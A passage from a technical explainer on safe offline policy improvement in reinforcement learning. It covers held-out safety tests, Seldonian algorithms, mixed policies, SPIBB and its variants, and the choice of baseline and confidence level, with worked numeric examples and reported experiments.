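The second branch applies when a policy's forecast falls below the baseline. If every forecast does, the search submits the policy that comes closest, which may still pass because forecasts are noisy. The second branch also guides the search by giving higher scores to failing policies that are nearer to passing. Thomas and colleagues used CMA-ES, a general-purpose method that tries batches of policies and moves towards those that score well. If all failing policies had the same score, their scores couldn't guide CMA-ES towards a passing one.

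The guarantee would still hold if any other learning algorithm supplied the candidate in line 2, but an algorithm that doesn't account for the safety test is more likely to produce a candidate that fails it.

### Forecasting the bound

The search has only the $n$ training trajectories, but the test will use $m$. The forecast based on Student's t therefore takes the mean and standard deviation from the training set and the sample size from the test set:

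$$\hat B_m = \bar X - \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

If the test set has four times as many trajectories as the training set, the forecast subtracts about half as much as a bound computed from the training set would. For the truncated inequality, $m$ also replaces $n$ in the penalties, and for the bootstrap, each resample contains $m$ values.

In the four-action example, 1,000 records give a training set of 200 and a test set of 800. Suppose again that the estimates equal the true values. A's bound from 200 records is 0.518, just below the baseline of 0.52, but its forecast bound for 800 records is 0.559. Without the adjustment for sample size, the search would wrongly find no policy likely to pass.

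After the split, C's forecast with 1,000 records is 0.516, so the constrained rule can't choose C, although it did when the whole log went into the bound. Holding out a fifth of the log raises the number of records each policy needs by a quarter, so C now needs about 1,060 instead of 850.

A policy whose forecast exactly equals the baseline has only about an even chance of passing, because the average return in the test set also varies by chance. C would pass in about 46% of test sets, and A in about 94%.

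### When a failing policy outscores a passing one

Thomas and colleagues predict returns with weighted importance sampling but compute bounds from ordinary importance-weighted returns. If both used the same average, the prediction would always be above the forecast bound. Every policy whose forecast bound reached the baseline would then score at least $V_0$, and every other policy would score less. With two different estimators, a policy whose forecast bound reaches the baseline can score lower than one whose forecast bound falls short.

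For instance, suppose the 200 training records contain A 160 times, with 80 successes. The weighted estimate for A is 80/160 = 0.50. The ordinary estimate is higher, at 0.571, because A is over-represented in the training set. A's forecast bound is 0.531, which is above the baseline of 0.52, so its score is its weighted estimate, 0.50. C has 13 successes, which give an ordinary estimate of 0.65 and a forecast bound of 0.506. That bound is below the baseline, so it becomes C's score, and the search ranks C above A.

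This many records of A would be unusual in this example, since the expected number is 140. With long trajectories, however, the average weight is often much further from 1.

The guarantee still holds, because the test still decides whether the site gets a new policy. But Thomas and colleagues describe choosing among the policies likely to pass whenever there are any, and the score doesn't quite do this. One remedy is to use the same estimator twice, as the bootstrap version in Thomas's dissertation does. Another is to score failing policies as $\hat B_m(\pi) - V_0$. That score is always negative, so it falls below any weighted estimate, which can't be negative if returns can't.

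### Why one data set can't both choose and test

Testing just two policies on the same log can raise the error rate to 2δ, and a real search involves far more than two.

Thomas describes a simpler algorithm that uses the whole log to calculate each policy's bound, chooses the policy with the highest bound, and returns it if that bound reaches the baseline. In preliminary experiments, the algorithm's error rates were "significantly too large". He compares the method to a scientist forming a hypothesis from some data and then testing it on the same data.

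In the earlier example with ten rare actions, each rare action succeeds half the time, the current policy's expected return is 0.53, and the best choice is A, with 0.60. With 1,000 records, a rare action needs at least 18 successes, when 10 are expected, for its 95% bound to reach 0.53. Each rare action has about a 1.4% chance of this, but in about 13% of logs at least one of the ten reaches 18. Its ordinary estimate is then at least 0.90, so a site that chose and tested on the same records would prefer it to A and replace the current policy with a worse one. If the site instead tests one chosen action on 800 fresh records, a rare action passes less than 2% of the time, however the site chose it.

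### Why the held-out test is valid after any search

If we fix the training set and any random numbers the search uses, the search always produces the same candidate $\pi_c$. The test trajectories are independent of the training set, so we can treat $\pi_c$ as a policy chosen in advance when we test it on them.

If $V(\pi_c) \ge V_0$, returning the candidate is not an error. If $V(\pi_c) < V_0$, the candidate passes only if its lower bound reaches $V_0$, which means that the bound exceeds the candidate's true expected return. By the definition of a lower bound, this has probability at most δ. Averaging over all possible training sets gives

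$$\Pr(\text{the algorithm returns a bad policy}) \;\le\; \delta\,\Pr\big(V(\pi_c) < V_0\big) \;\le\; \delta$$

The argument holds regardless of how many policies the search compared or how well it predicted their returns. A better search lowers the error rate, because the middle expression contains the probability that the candidate is bad.

The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the times when it returns no policy. Thomas gives the example of a baseline so high that no policy can reach it. An algorithm that returns a policy 5% of the time and "No Solution Found" otherwise meets the definition with δ = 0.05, although every policy it returns falls below the baseline. He contrasts this with conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm with a stronger guarantee. If the current policy is far enough from optimal, that algorithm will very probably replace it with a better one.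 But on his test grid, it needed more trajectories to change the policy once than his own methods needed to get close to the best policy.

The proof requires the training and test sets to be independent. If the site split its log by visit, a person's first visit could be in the training set and their second in the test set, so the candidate would depend on people who also appear in the test. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by keeping each user's whole trajectory in one file.

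The proof also needs a bound that errs with probability at most δ for every fixed policy. Student's t and the bootstrap don't guarantee this, and the search may choose a policy for which their approximations are poor. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) addresses a similar problem in a test of whether an algorithm can be made fairer or more accurate. It shows that the test is valid for large samples even when the candidate algorithm comes from a search on training data. But its proof assumes regularity conditions that hold uniformly over all possible candidates, because the chosen candidate can change as the sample grows.

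### Candidates that fail the test

The held-out test stops the site from deploying a bad policy, but the search can still waste the test on one. Because the search selects policies with favourable forecasts, it tends to select those whose forecasts are too favourable. The optimizer's curse therefore affects the predicted bound as well.

Thomas and colleagues report that with few trajectories, their search tends to find a policy that seems certain to pass the safety test easily but then fails it. Thomas lists this as an open problem in his dissertation.

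In the example with ten rare actions, the 200 training records contain about two successes for each rare action. If a rare action has four successes, its ordinary estimate is 1.0 and its forecast bound is 0.59, above the baseline of 0.53. At least one of the ten has four or more successes in about 78% of logs. When the search uses weighted estimates for its predictions, it submits a rare action in about 70% of logs, and the test nearly always rejects it.

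Policy A would have passed the test about 88% of the time. But the search usually doesn't submit it, so the site adopts A in only about a quarter of logs. In nearly all the others, the site keeps its current policy, so it misses most of its chances to improve even though the error rate is far below 5%.

### Batch results on mountain car

Thomas and colleagues tried this unrestricted search on mountain car with logs of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories. The search therefore had only 10 trajectories from the smallest log and 1,000 from the largest. The baseline was an estimate of the initial policy's return, and δ was 0.05. They rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged the results over 100 trials.

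With 50 trajectories, the version using the truncated inequality never changed the policy. With 200, the t-test and bootstrap versions reached an average return of about 0.6. With 900, the truncated version also found improvements. All three versions reached an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories. The bootstrap version needed the least data and the truncated version the most.

In these averages, a trial that ends in "No Solution Found" counts as the initial policy, so an average of 0.6 could come from many modest improvements or from a few large ones. This ambiguity does not arise at 5,000 trajectories, because every trial of that size returned a new policy when Thomas repeated the experiment with refined estimators for his dissertation.

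He also ran the algorithm on a small grid, where no version with an unrestricted search changed the policy from 50 trajectories of data, but every version improved it from 700.

### Seldonian algorithms and wider margins

The safety test can measure something other than return. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) lets the user constrain one or more measures of undesirable behaviour and set a tolerated probability δ of violating each constraint. An algorithm is "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if its output violates each constraint with probability at most that constraint's δ. If this guarantee relies on an approximation such as Student's t, the algorithm is "quasi-Seldonian". *High Confidence Policy Improvement* is a special case of this framework in which the only undesirable behaviour is a low expected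 return.

The algorithms in the 2019 paper have the same two parts, candidate selection on 20% of the data and a safety test on the other 80%. One predicts students' grades while limiting the difference between the average errors for men and women. It looks for the solution with the lowest squared error. If a solution seems likely to fail the safety test, its score is instead the largest possible squared error plus the amount by which it is forecast to exceed the limit. A solution that seems likely to fail therefore never ranks above one that seems likely to pass, which removes the ordering problem in the 2015 score.

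Candidate selection also changes the forecast. In the t-test versions, it doubles the margin, so that for a lower bound on return the requirement would be

$$\bar X - \frac{2s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \;\ge\; V_0$$

The safety test itself still uses the ordinary margin. The paper doubles the margin in the forecast because optimistic forecasts can cause an algorithm to return "No Solution Found" frequently when it could safely have returned a solution. If the training estimates were exact, a policy that only just met the doubled requirement would pass the test 95% of the time at δ = 0.05, compared with half the time for one that only just met the original requirement.

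In the example with ten rare actions, doubling the margin raises the share of logs in which the site adopts A from a quarter to about 80%. A rare action now needs seven successes in the training set, instead of four, for its forecast to reach the baseline, and at least one rare action does so in only about 4% of logs. A's forecast, which averages 0.518, is often slightly below the baseline too, but the second branch of the score then usually chooses A because its forecast is the highest. The search submits A in about 90% of logs.

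The wider margin also delays the selection of good policies with few records. In the original four-action example, B's forecast reaches the baseline at about 1,700 records with the ordinary margin and at about 6,800 with the doubled one. If the estimates are accurate, the doubled margin makes the site choose A or C throughout that range, although B is better and would probably pass. Doubling is a rule of thumb, and whether it helps depends on how many poor policies with noisy estimates the search includes.

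In 2019, Thomas and colleagues compared a Seldonian algorithm with the highest-prediction rule in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before a meal and each trajectory is one day. The Seldonian algorithm had to avoid making low blood sugar more common. The comparison algorithm was nearly the same but had no constraint, and it returned the policy with the highest importance sampling estimate. It often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, although its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

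### How to divide the log

A larger training set makes the search more reliable but leaves less data for the test. This table shows both effects compared with using the whole log.

| Share of the log used for the search | Standard error in the search | Margin in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 times as large | 1.03 times as large |
| 20% | 2.2 times as large | 1.12 times as large |
| 50% | 1.4 times as large | 1.41 times as large |

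Thomas calls his one-fifth share a heuristic and leaves a better choice to future work. The right share depends on how much there is to choose. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) used only 583 of its hospital trajectories (5%) for preliminary tasks such as setting the parameters of its hypotheses, and kept the other 11,094 for testing. A search over all policies can overfit far more easily and probably needs more than 5%.

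*Test and Measure for Partial Mean Dependence Based on Machine Learning Methods* (2022) uses the data to choose the ratio for a test of whether some variables help to predict an outcome. It shuffles those variables to remove any real effect, and runs the test about 200 times at each of several ratios. Then it takes the smallest ratio at which the share of false positives stays within the allowed limit. This wouldn't show which ratio is best for a policy test with an exact bound, because the error rate is at most δ at every ratio. The site needs the ratio that gives a good policy the best chance of being both chosen and approved.

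The same paper combines results from many random splits, because the outcome of a single split depends partly on luck. Combining results is harder with policies, since each split may produce a different candidate, and evidence for one candidate is not evidence for another.

A site could also divide the data used for the search. For one of their advertising algorithms, Theocharous and colleagues train on one file, use a second to pick the training iteration with the best policy, and save a third for the final evaluation. *Available Guardrails* (2026) does something similar for classifiers that may decline to answer. It builds eight candidate designs on half of its planning data and compares them on the other half, keeping the thresholds from the first half. Overfitting therefore distorts the comparison less, although picking the best of eight scores still introduces some optimism. The paper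 then tests the winner on separate data.

Thomas suggests submitting several candidates, each with an equal share of δ. With two candidates at δ = 0.025 each, A's chance of passing in the example with ten rare actions would fall from 88% to about 80%, but the second candidate could still pass if the first failed.

A site could avoid dividing δ by adapting the final test in *Available Guardrails*, which fixes a starting threshold on the planning data, then tests lower and lower thresholds and stops at the first failure. The site would fix the order of its policies before looking at the test set, test each policy at the full δ, and stop at the first one that fails. It could approve a bad policy only if it approved the earliest bad policy on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The order matters, though, because a single failure near the top leaves every policy below it untested.

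## Keeping the new policy close to the current one

When the training set is small, the policies with the highest estimated returns are often very different from the current one, and these estimates come from a few trajectories with large weights. A site can avoid many of these policies by searching only among those close to the current one. These closer policies have narrower bounds, but the search may miss the best policy.

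### Mixing the two policies

Thomas and colleagues do this with *mixed policies*. Write $\pi_0$ for the current policy, $\pi$ for any other policy and α for a number between 0 and 1. The mixed policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$$

The search fixes α and varies $\pi$. Suppose the current policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5. The mixed policy then takes that action with a probability between 0.2, if $\pi$ never takes it, and 0.7, if $\pi$ always does.

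Mixing $\pi$ with the current policy also limits the importance weights if the current policy produced the log. For one decision, the mixed policy's weight is $1 - \alpha + \alpha r$, where $r$ is the weight of $\pi$. If the current policy takes an action 2% of the time, $r$ can be as large as 50, but the mixed policy's weight is at most 25.5 with α = 0.5 and 5.9 with α = 0.1.

The effect is much larger for long trajectories, because the weights multiply. Since $r$ averages 1, the average square of the mixed weight for one decision is

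$$1 + \alpha^2\big(\mathbb{E}[r^2] - 1\big)$$

In the earlier example, A earns a click on 30% of visits and B on 10%, and the current policy picks between them at random. If each visitor now comes ten times and $\pi$ always shows A, the average squared weight over the ten visits is 1,024 for $\pi$ and only 9.3 for the mixed policy with α = 0.5. The current policy earns 2.0 clicks per visitor. The last column shows how many visitors the log needs before the 95% Student's t bound reaches 2.0, if the estimates equal the true values.

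| α | Expected clicks | Largest possible weight | Visitors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 760 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 420 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 58 | 930 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1,024 | 30,700 |

Going halfway to the new policy gives half the gain but needs about 3% of the data. Very small values of α are less useful because an improvement of 0.1 clicks is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between visitors.

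When each trajectory has only one decision, mixing doesn't make a policy easier to approve. In the four-action example, always taking B needs about 1,360 records for its bound to reach the baseline, and the half-and-half mixture needs about 1,390. These counts are close because mixing cuts both the gain and the noise roughly in half. Mixing still limits the damage if B turns out to be bad.

The cap on the gain can be severe when a plan works only if the policy follows it completely. In the earlier task with 50 decisions, only one exact sequence of actions earns anything. A policy that mixes the perfect policy equally with a random one takes each correct action with probability 0.75, so it completes the sequence less than once in a million attempts.

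Thomas takes $\pi_0$ to be the behaviour policy if there is only one, or the policy that learning started from. Otherwise he suggests a policy that picks every action with equal probability. This uniform policy still limits how far the search can go, but it doesn't necessarily keep the weights small, because it may be very different from the policies that produced the log.

### Choosing α by cross-validation

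If α is too large, the search overfits, and if it is too small, the search can't improve much. Thomas and colleagues choose it by *k-fold cross-validation*, a standard way to estimate how well a choice will hold up on new data. For each value of α, the algorithm does the following with the training set:

1. Divide the trajectories into $k$ parts of about equal size.
2. Leave out one part and search the others for the mixed policy with the highest score, using the same score as in the unrestricted search.
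3. Compute this policy's score on the part left out.
4. Repeat for every part and average the $k$ scores.

The algorithm then takes the α with the highest average and searches again using the whole training set. Thomas and colleagues set $k$ to the smaller of 20 and half the number of training trajectories.

A large α allows the search to pick a policy whose high estimate comes from one or two lucky trajectories. The part left out in cross-validation probably contains nothing similar, so the policy gets a low score there. These scores are noisy because the parts are small. A log of 400 trajectories has a training set of 80, so each of the 20 parts contains only four trajectories. None of this affects the guarantee, because cross-validation doesn't use the test set.

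On mountain car, cross-validation reduced the data that the truncated version needed to find improvements from 900 trajectories to 400.

Thomas and colleagues also tested a version that runs each approved policy, collects more data with it and searches again. Cross-validation helped early on, when there were few trajectories. Using it for the whole run took much longer and didn't improve the results much, so they stopped using it after the first new policy.

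Repeated updates also make the cap on the gain less of a problem, because each new policy collects data closer to what better policies would produce. With 200 trajectories on mountain car and no mixing, repeated updates raised the average return of the t-test and bootstrap versions from about 0.6 to between 0.7 and 0.86. The repeated version reuses old test data, so the proof no longer covers it after the first change of policy. In the experiments, the repeated version wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on mountain car and never on the other two tasks.

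### Copying the current policy where records are scarce

A single α restricts the new policy equally everywhere, even in situations with thousands of records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces SPIBB, a method that restricts the new policy only where data are scarce. "Baseline" in the method's name means the current policy, not its expected return.

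SPIBB builds a model from the log, using the average reward and the frequency of each next situation for every pair of a situation and an action. If a pair has fewer records than a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the current policy's probability for that action. In each situation, it gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest value in the model among those with enough records.

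Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with one situation and four actions:

| Action | Current probability | Estimated value | Enough records? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but SPIBB doesn't take it more often than the current policy does, because it was tried too rarely for the estimate to be reliable. SPIBB also keeps taking action 1, which has the lowest estimate. The variant in the last column can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. Laroche and colleagues have no safety guarantee for this variant, although it usually did better in their experiments.

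A higher threshold makes SPIBB more cautious. In our four-action example with 1,000 records, the log has about 700 records of A, 180 of D, 100 of C and 20 of B. With a threshold of 150, SPIBB can only move probability from D to A, and the expected return is 0.61. With a threshold of 50, it takes C 98% of the time and B 2%, for an expected return of 0.663. With a threshold of 10, it always takes B, for an expected return of 0.80, but it relies on only about 20 records to do so.

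The example with ten rare actions showed the risk of doing that. With a threshold of 50, SPIBB keeps each rare action at the current policy's 2% probability and gives the remaining 80% to A. In practically every log, the resulting policy has an expected return of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for the current policy and 0.60 for always taking A.

### The guarantee and its size

Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that SPIBB returns and $\hat V$ for expected return in the model. The problem has $S$ situations and $K$ actions, returns never exceed $V_{\max}$ in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor. With probability at least 1 − δ,

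$$V(\hat\pi) - V(\pi_0) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - \hat V(\pi_0) - \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SK\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

The true improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus a penalty. A higher threshold reduces the penalty but also reduces the possible improvement. The guarantee holds only if the set of situations is finite and the current policy produced the log.

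Laroche and colleagues derive the threshold from an older result by Petrik and colleagues (2016). If every pair of a situation and an action has at least

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2SK\,2^S}{\delta}$$

records, the policy that is best in the model is very probably at most ζ worse than the current one. SPIBB's contribution is to allow some pairs to have fewer records by copying the current policy there.

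These numbers are far too large to use. Laroche and colleagues' main test problem is a grid with 25 positions and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. For ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 8.2 million records of every pair. The penalty in SPIBB's own guarantee is twice as large for the same count, so reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each. The experiments mostly used thresholds between 5 and 100. At a threshold of 20, the penalty is about 128, so the guarantee gives no useful bound on a return that can't exceed 1.

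The same looseness affects a method from Petrik and colleagues that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. The theory sets this penalty at about 100 divided by the square root of the number of records. Laroche and colleagues found that the method worked on the grid when they replaced 100 with 0.003. At 0.002 or below the penalty had no effect, and at 0.004 or above the resulting policy avoided the goal. The method also includes a safety test, which failed every time.

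"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB) suggests that one factor of two in its proof may be unnecessary, but removing it would only reduce the required count to a quarter. In practice, users have to tune $N_\wedge$, and the evidence that SPIBB is safe comes from experiments rather than from the theorem.

The guarantee scales better with trajectory length than importance sampling does. For a fixed $V_{\max}$, the penalty is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. The data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with trajectory length.

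### SPIBB compared with selection by importance sampling

In the grid, the agent moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and earns 1 when it reaches the far corner. The current policy's expected return is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs at each of several sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, and trained a policy on each log with every method. They report the mean return over all these policies and over the worst 1%. The worst-1% mean measures how badly a site could do with an unlucky log, not how much a policy's return varies from run to run.

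| Method | Mean return | Worst 1% of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy in the model | Above the current policy, but far from optimal | Very poor, sometimes even with large logs |
| Importance-sampling selection | More cautious with small logs, slightly better than the row above with large ones | Nearly safe |
| Reward penalty, tuned | Among the two best | Below the current policy with small logs |
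| SPIBB | Close behind the best | Safe, except with very small logs and a low threshold |
| SPIBB variant | Among the two best | Above the current policy |

The predicted return of the best policy in the model tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse), because even a large log may contain only one or two records of an action that the current policy rarely takes.

For the importance-sampling comparison, Laroche and colleagues trained one policy, mixed it with the current policy in steps of 10%, and chose the mixture with the highest lower bound on held-out data. This method applies the highest-bound rule to mixed policies rather than using the constrained algorithm of Thomas and colleagues.

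The experiment used the Student's t bound at a confidence level of only 10%, because this gave the best compromise between mean return and safety of the levels tested. At that level, the formula adds about 1.28 standard errors to the estimate instead of subtracting them, so if two candidates have the same estimated return, the rule selects the more uncertain one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how SPIBB would compare with a constrained search and a 95% safety test.

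SPIBB's advantage also depends on the current policy. On randomly generated problems with a very good current policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of cases. With a poor current policy, choosing the policy that performed best in the model gave better average returns and was also safe. SPIBB was too cautious in that setting when logs were small. These results agree with the theory of cautious rules.

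### When nobody recorded the current policy

SPIBB needs the current policy's probabilities, which some organisations don't have. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from how often each action appears in the log. Estimating them adds another penalty to the guarantee. This penalty depends on the number of trajectories, and changing the threshold can't reduce it. In the grid above, it would be about 5 even with 10,000 trajectories, so this guarantee is also uninformative.

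They tested the method on a simulated helicopter that must fly towards a corner and land there, for a reward between −1 and 10. Positions and speeds are continuous, so they replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the log contains. The table shows results over 1,000 logs of each size. The 1% level is the return that 99% of the trained policies exceeded.

| Method | Mean, 3,000 steps | 1% level | Mean, 10,000 steps | 1% level |
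|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Unrestricted learning | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Reward penalty | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| SPIBB | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated probabilities | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated probabilities | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |

The estimates here come from a neural network that predicts the logged actions. With 10,000 steps, the reward penalty's mean was close to SPIBB's, but its 1% level was far lower. With the smaller logs, even SPIBB with the true probabilities did worse than the current policy about 7% of the time.

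Soft-SPIBB (Nadjahi et al., 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on the total change to the policy in each situation, where the change in each action's probability is multiplied by the uncertainty about that action. A rarely tried action can therefore become slightly more likely, which SPIBB forbids. The proven guarantee is looser than SPIBB's, but Soft-SPIBB had better results in every column.

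### Learning how much to change

Sohn, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *BRPO*, return to mixing but let the weight vary. Their method, batch residual policy optimization, learns a policy $\rho$ together with a weight $\lambda(s,a)$ for each situation and action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \big(1-\lambda(s,a)\big)\,\pi_0(a \mid s) + \lambda(s,a)\,\rho(a \mid s)$$

The weights must make the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. This happens automatically when the weight depends only on the situation.

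The method chooses $\rho$ and λ together to maximise a lower bound on the improvement over the current policy. This bound is an expected gain minus a penalty. The gain depends on how much better the favoured actions are than the current policy's average choice in the same situation. The penalty is the product of two measures of how much the policy changes, one of which gives more weight to actions whose values differ a lot from that average. Multiplying every λ by a constant $c$ multiplies the gain by $c$ and the penalty by $c^2$. If the expected gain is positive, a small enough change therefore always has a positive lower bound, and the best size of change depends on the ratio of gain to penalty.

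This limit is valid if the site knows the current policy's action values exactly. But the method estimates them from the log, and the penalty contains no term for the number of records, so the limit is not a high-confidence lower bound. Sohn and colleagues leave a finite-sample analysis to future work. To make the calculation practical, they also replace a maximum over starting situations with an average. This can make the penalty too small, so even with exact values, the quantity they maximise may exceed the proven limit.

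The experiments used three simulated control tasks, with five logs of 100,000 steps for each. The logs differed in how often the behaviour policy acted at random. The new method's average return was higher than the behaviour policy's on all 15 logs. It also beat a version with one constant weight on 13 logs and a neural-network version of SPIBB on 14. On a pole-balancing task with 5% random actions, for example, the returns were 336 for the new method, 221 for the constant weight, 219 for the behaviour policy and 29 for SPIBB.

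These results are averages over only five training runs, often with large variation between them, and they don't include a worst percentile. Sohn and colleagues also report each method at its best settings, which they found by running the policies in the simulator. A site with only a log can't tune settings this way. The same objection applies to the thresholds and confidence levels in the grid experiments.

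### Testing a restricted policy

A site could run the held-out safety test on a policy from any of these methods, because the test is valid no matter how the search produced the candidate. The test would provide the guarantee that SPIBB lacks at practical thresholds and that residual policy optimization doesn't offer.

But a policy can be well supported by SPIBB's standard and still have very large importance weights. In the ten-visit example, 5,000 visitors provide about 25,000 records of each advertisement. That is enough data on both for SPIBB to produce a policy that always shows A, but this policy would need about 30,700 visitors to pass the importance-sampling test. The half-and-half mixture would pass easily, with a bound of about 2.28 clicks against the baseline of 2.0.

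SPIBB needs less data here because it assumes that the chance of a click depends only on the recorded situation and the advertisement. If visitors grow tired of A and the site doesn't record how often they have seen it, the model will overestimate the return from always showing A. The importance-sampling test doesn't make this assumption, because it uses the returns of whole trajectories. A site that trusts its description of visitors can therefore use SPIBB to make a larger change with the same log. Otherwise, it would do better to start with the mixture and collect more data.

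## Setting the baseline and the confidence level, and the cost of not deploying

The user of a safety test chooses the baseline and δ. The baseline determines which policies count as bad, and δ limits how often the algorithm may return a bad policy. A site might set the baseline above the current policy's expected return if a small improvement isn't worth the trouble of switching, or below it if the new policy is cheaper to run.

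The user has to fix the baseline and the confidence level before seeing any test results. Thomas describes a plot used at Adobe Research that shows a policy's lower bounds at every confidence level, and he warns that these bounds don't all hold at once. If the user looks at the plot and accepts any policy that passes at 90% or higher, the user is applying a 90% rule, even to a policy that passes at 97%.

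### What the guarantee promises

Thomas's counterexample shows that an algorithm can meet the definition of safety without ever returning a good policy. An algorithm that declines to return a policy 95% of the time is safe even if every policy it does return is bad, and one that always declines is also safe.

The guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 95%, the algorithm will either decline to return a policy or return one that reaches the baseline. It does not mean that a returned policy reaches the baseline with 95% confidence. In his dissertation, Thomas renamed "high confidence policy improvement" to "safe policy improvement" because the old name wrongly implied that an improvement was very likely.

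Even with a real safety test, the share of approved policies that are bad depends on what the search submits. In the example with ten rare actions, the unrestricted search submits a rare action in about 70% of logs and A in the rest. The site adopts a bad policy in 1.2% of logs, but about 4% of the policies it adopts are bad. If the search submitted A in only 1% of logs, about two thirds of the adopted policies would be bad.

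### When the baseline is an estimate

The definition treats the baseline as a fixed number, but nobody knows the current policy's expected return exactly, so Thomas and colleagues use an estimate. The guarantee is then relative to that estimate. If the estimate is too low, a policy can pass the test and still be worse than the current one.

Suppose a candidate is very slightly worse than the current policy. The site estimates the two returns from separate logs of the same size, and the values it averages have the same variance in both. The test subtracts a margin for error in the candidate's estimate but not in the baseline. The standard error of the difference is √2 times the one used to set the margin, so the candidate passes about 12% of the time instead of 5%. If the baseline is estimated from ten times as much data as the candidate's return, the candidate passes 5.8% of the time.

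One solution is to compute an upper bound for the current policy and a lower bound for the candidate, each with an error probability of δ/2, and require the lower bound to reach the upper one. This is valid but wasteful. If the current policy produced the log, the site can bound the difference directly, using one value for each trajectory:

$$D_i = w(h_i)\,G(h_i) - G(h_i) = \big(w(h_i) - 1\big)\,G(h_i)$$

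The expected value of $D_i$ is the candidate's improvement over the current policy. The site approves the candidate if the lower bound on this improvement is at least zero, and it doesn't need a separate baseline. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(wG) + \mathrm{Var}(G) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(wG,\,G)$$

The covariance is usually positive, because a trajectory with a high return raises both estimates. This table shows how many records each method needs to establish an improvement in the four-action example, using Student's t bounds and assuming the estimates equal the true values.

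| Policy | Two separate bounds | Baseline known exactly | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 870 | 210 | 72 |
| Always C | 1,740 | 850 | 800 |
| Always B | 2,250 | 1,360 | 1,340 |

For A, bounding the difference is better than even knowing the baseline exactly. The current policy already takes A 70% of the time, so the estimates for A and the current policy tend to be too high or too low together, and subtracting them removes much of the error. For B, subtracting hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from a few records with a weight of 50.

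Bounding the difference also makes small changes easier to approve. In the ten-visit example, a policy that went 10% of the way towards always showing A needed 760 visitors to pass, because ordinary variation between visitors hid its small improvement. With a bound on the difference, it needs about 185. A policy that goes halfway still needs about 875, down from 930.

The truncated inequality requires non-negative values, but $D_i$ can be as low as minus the largest possible return. The site can add that largest return to every value and subtract it from the final bound. If several policies produced the log, the current policy's returns need importance weights too. Poor coverage of the current policy could then make the bound on the improvement too high.

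### The case for ignoring the bound

A site that keeps its current policy loses clicks if the new one is better. In the advertising simulator, the new policy's true click rate was 0.496% per visit, compared with 0.432% for the current one. Thomas treats 25,000 trajectories as a week of data for a small company. At ten visits per trajectory, such a company would get about 1,080 clicks a week under its current policy and would lose about 160 additional clicks for each week it delayed switching. The test doesn't account for this loss, since δ limits only how often the site adopts a bad policy.

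Someone who cares only about expected return can object to the idea of a safety test. The *posterior mean* of Δ, the new policy's improvement over the current one, is the expected value of Δ given the log and the site's prior beliefs. If the posterior mean is positive, the new policy has the higher expected return, so on this view the site should deploy it however wide the bound is. Keeping the current policy is also a decision, and the objector sees no special reason to treat it as the default.

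The standard reference for this argument in health economics is Claxton's *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* restates the argument that statistical significance is irrelevant to a choice between two treatments and that only their mean net benefits should count. This also applies in practice. According to *Exploring graphical approaches to assess the impact of an additional trial*, when NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for Britain's health service, uses an economic model, adoption depends on which treatment has the larger net benefit.

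The objection is stronger for an organisation that makes many such decisions, because it can pool the risk over independent projects, as *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* points out. Suppose an organisation has 100 independent proposals, each with a posterior mean improvement one posterior standard deviation above zero. Each proposal has a 16% chance of making things worse, so a 95% rule rejects all of them. If the organisation accepts them all, its expected total gain is ten times the standard deviation of that total, so it is practically certain to benefit overall.

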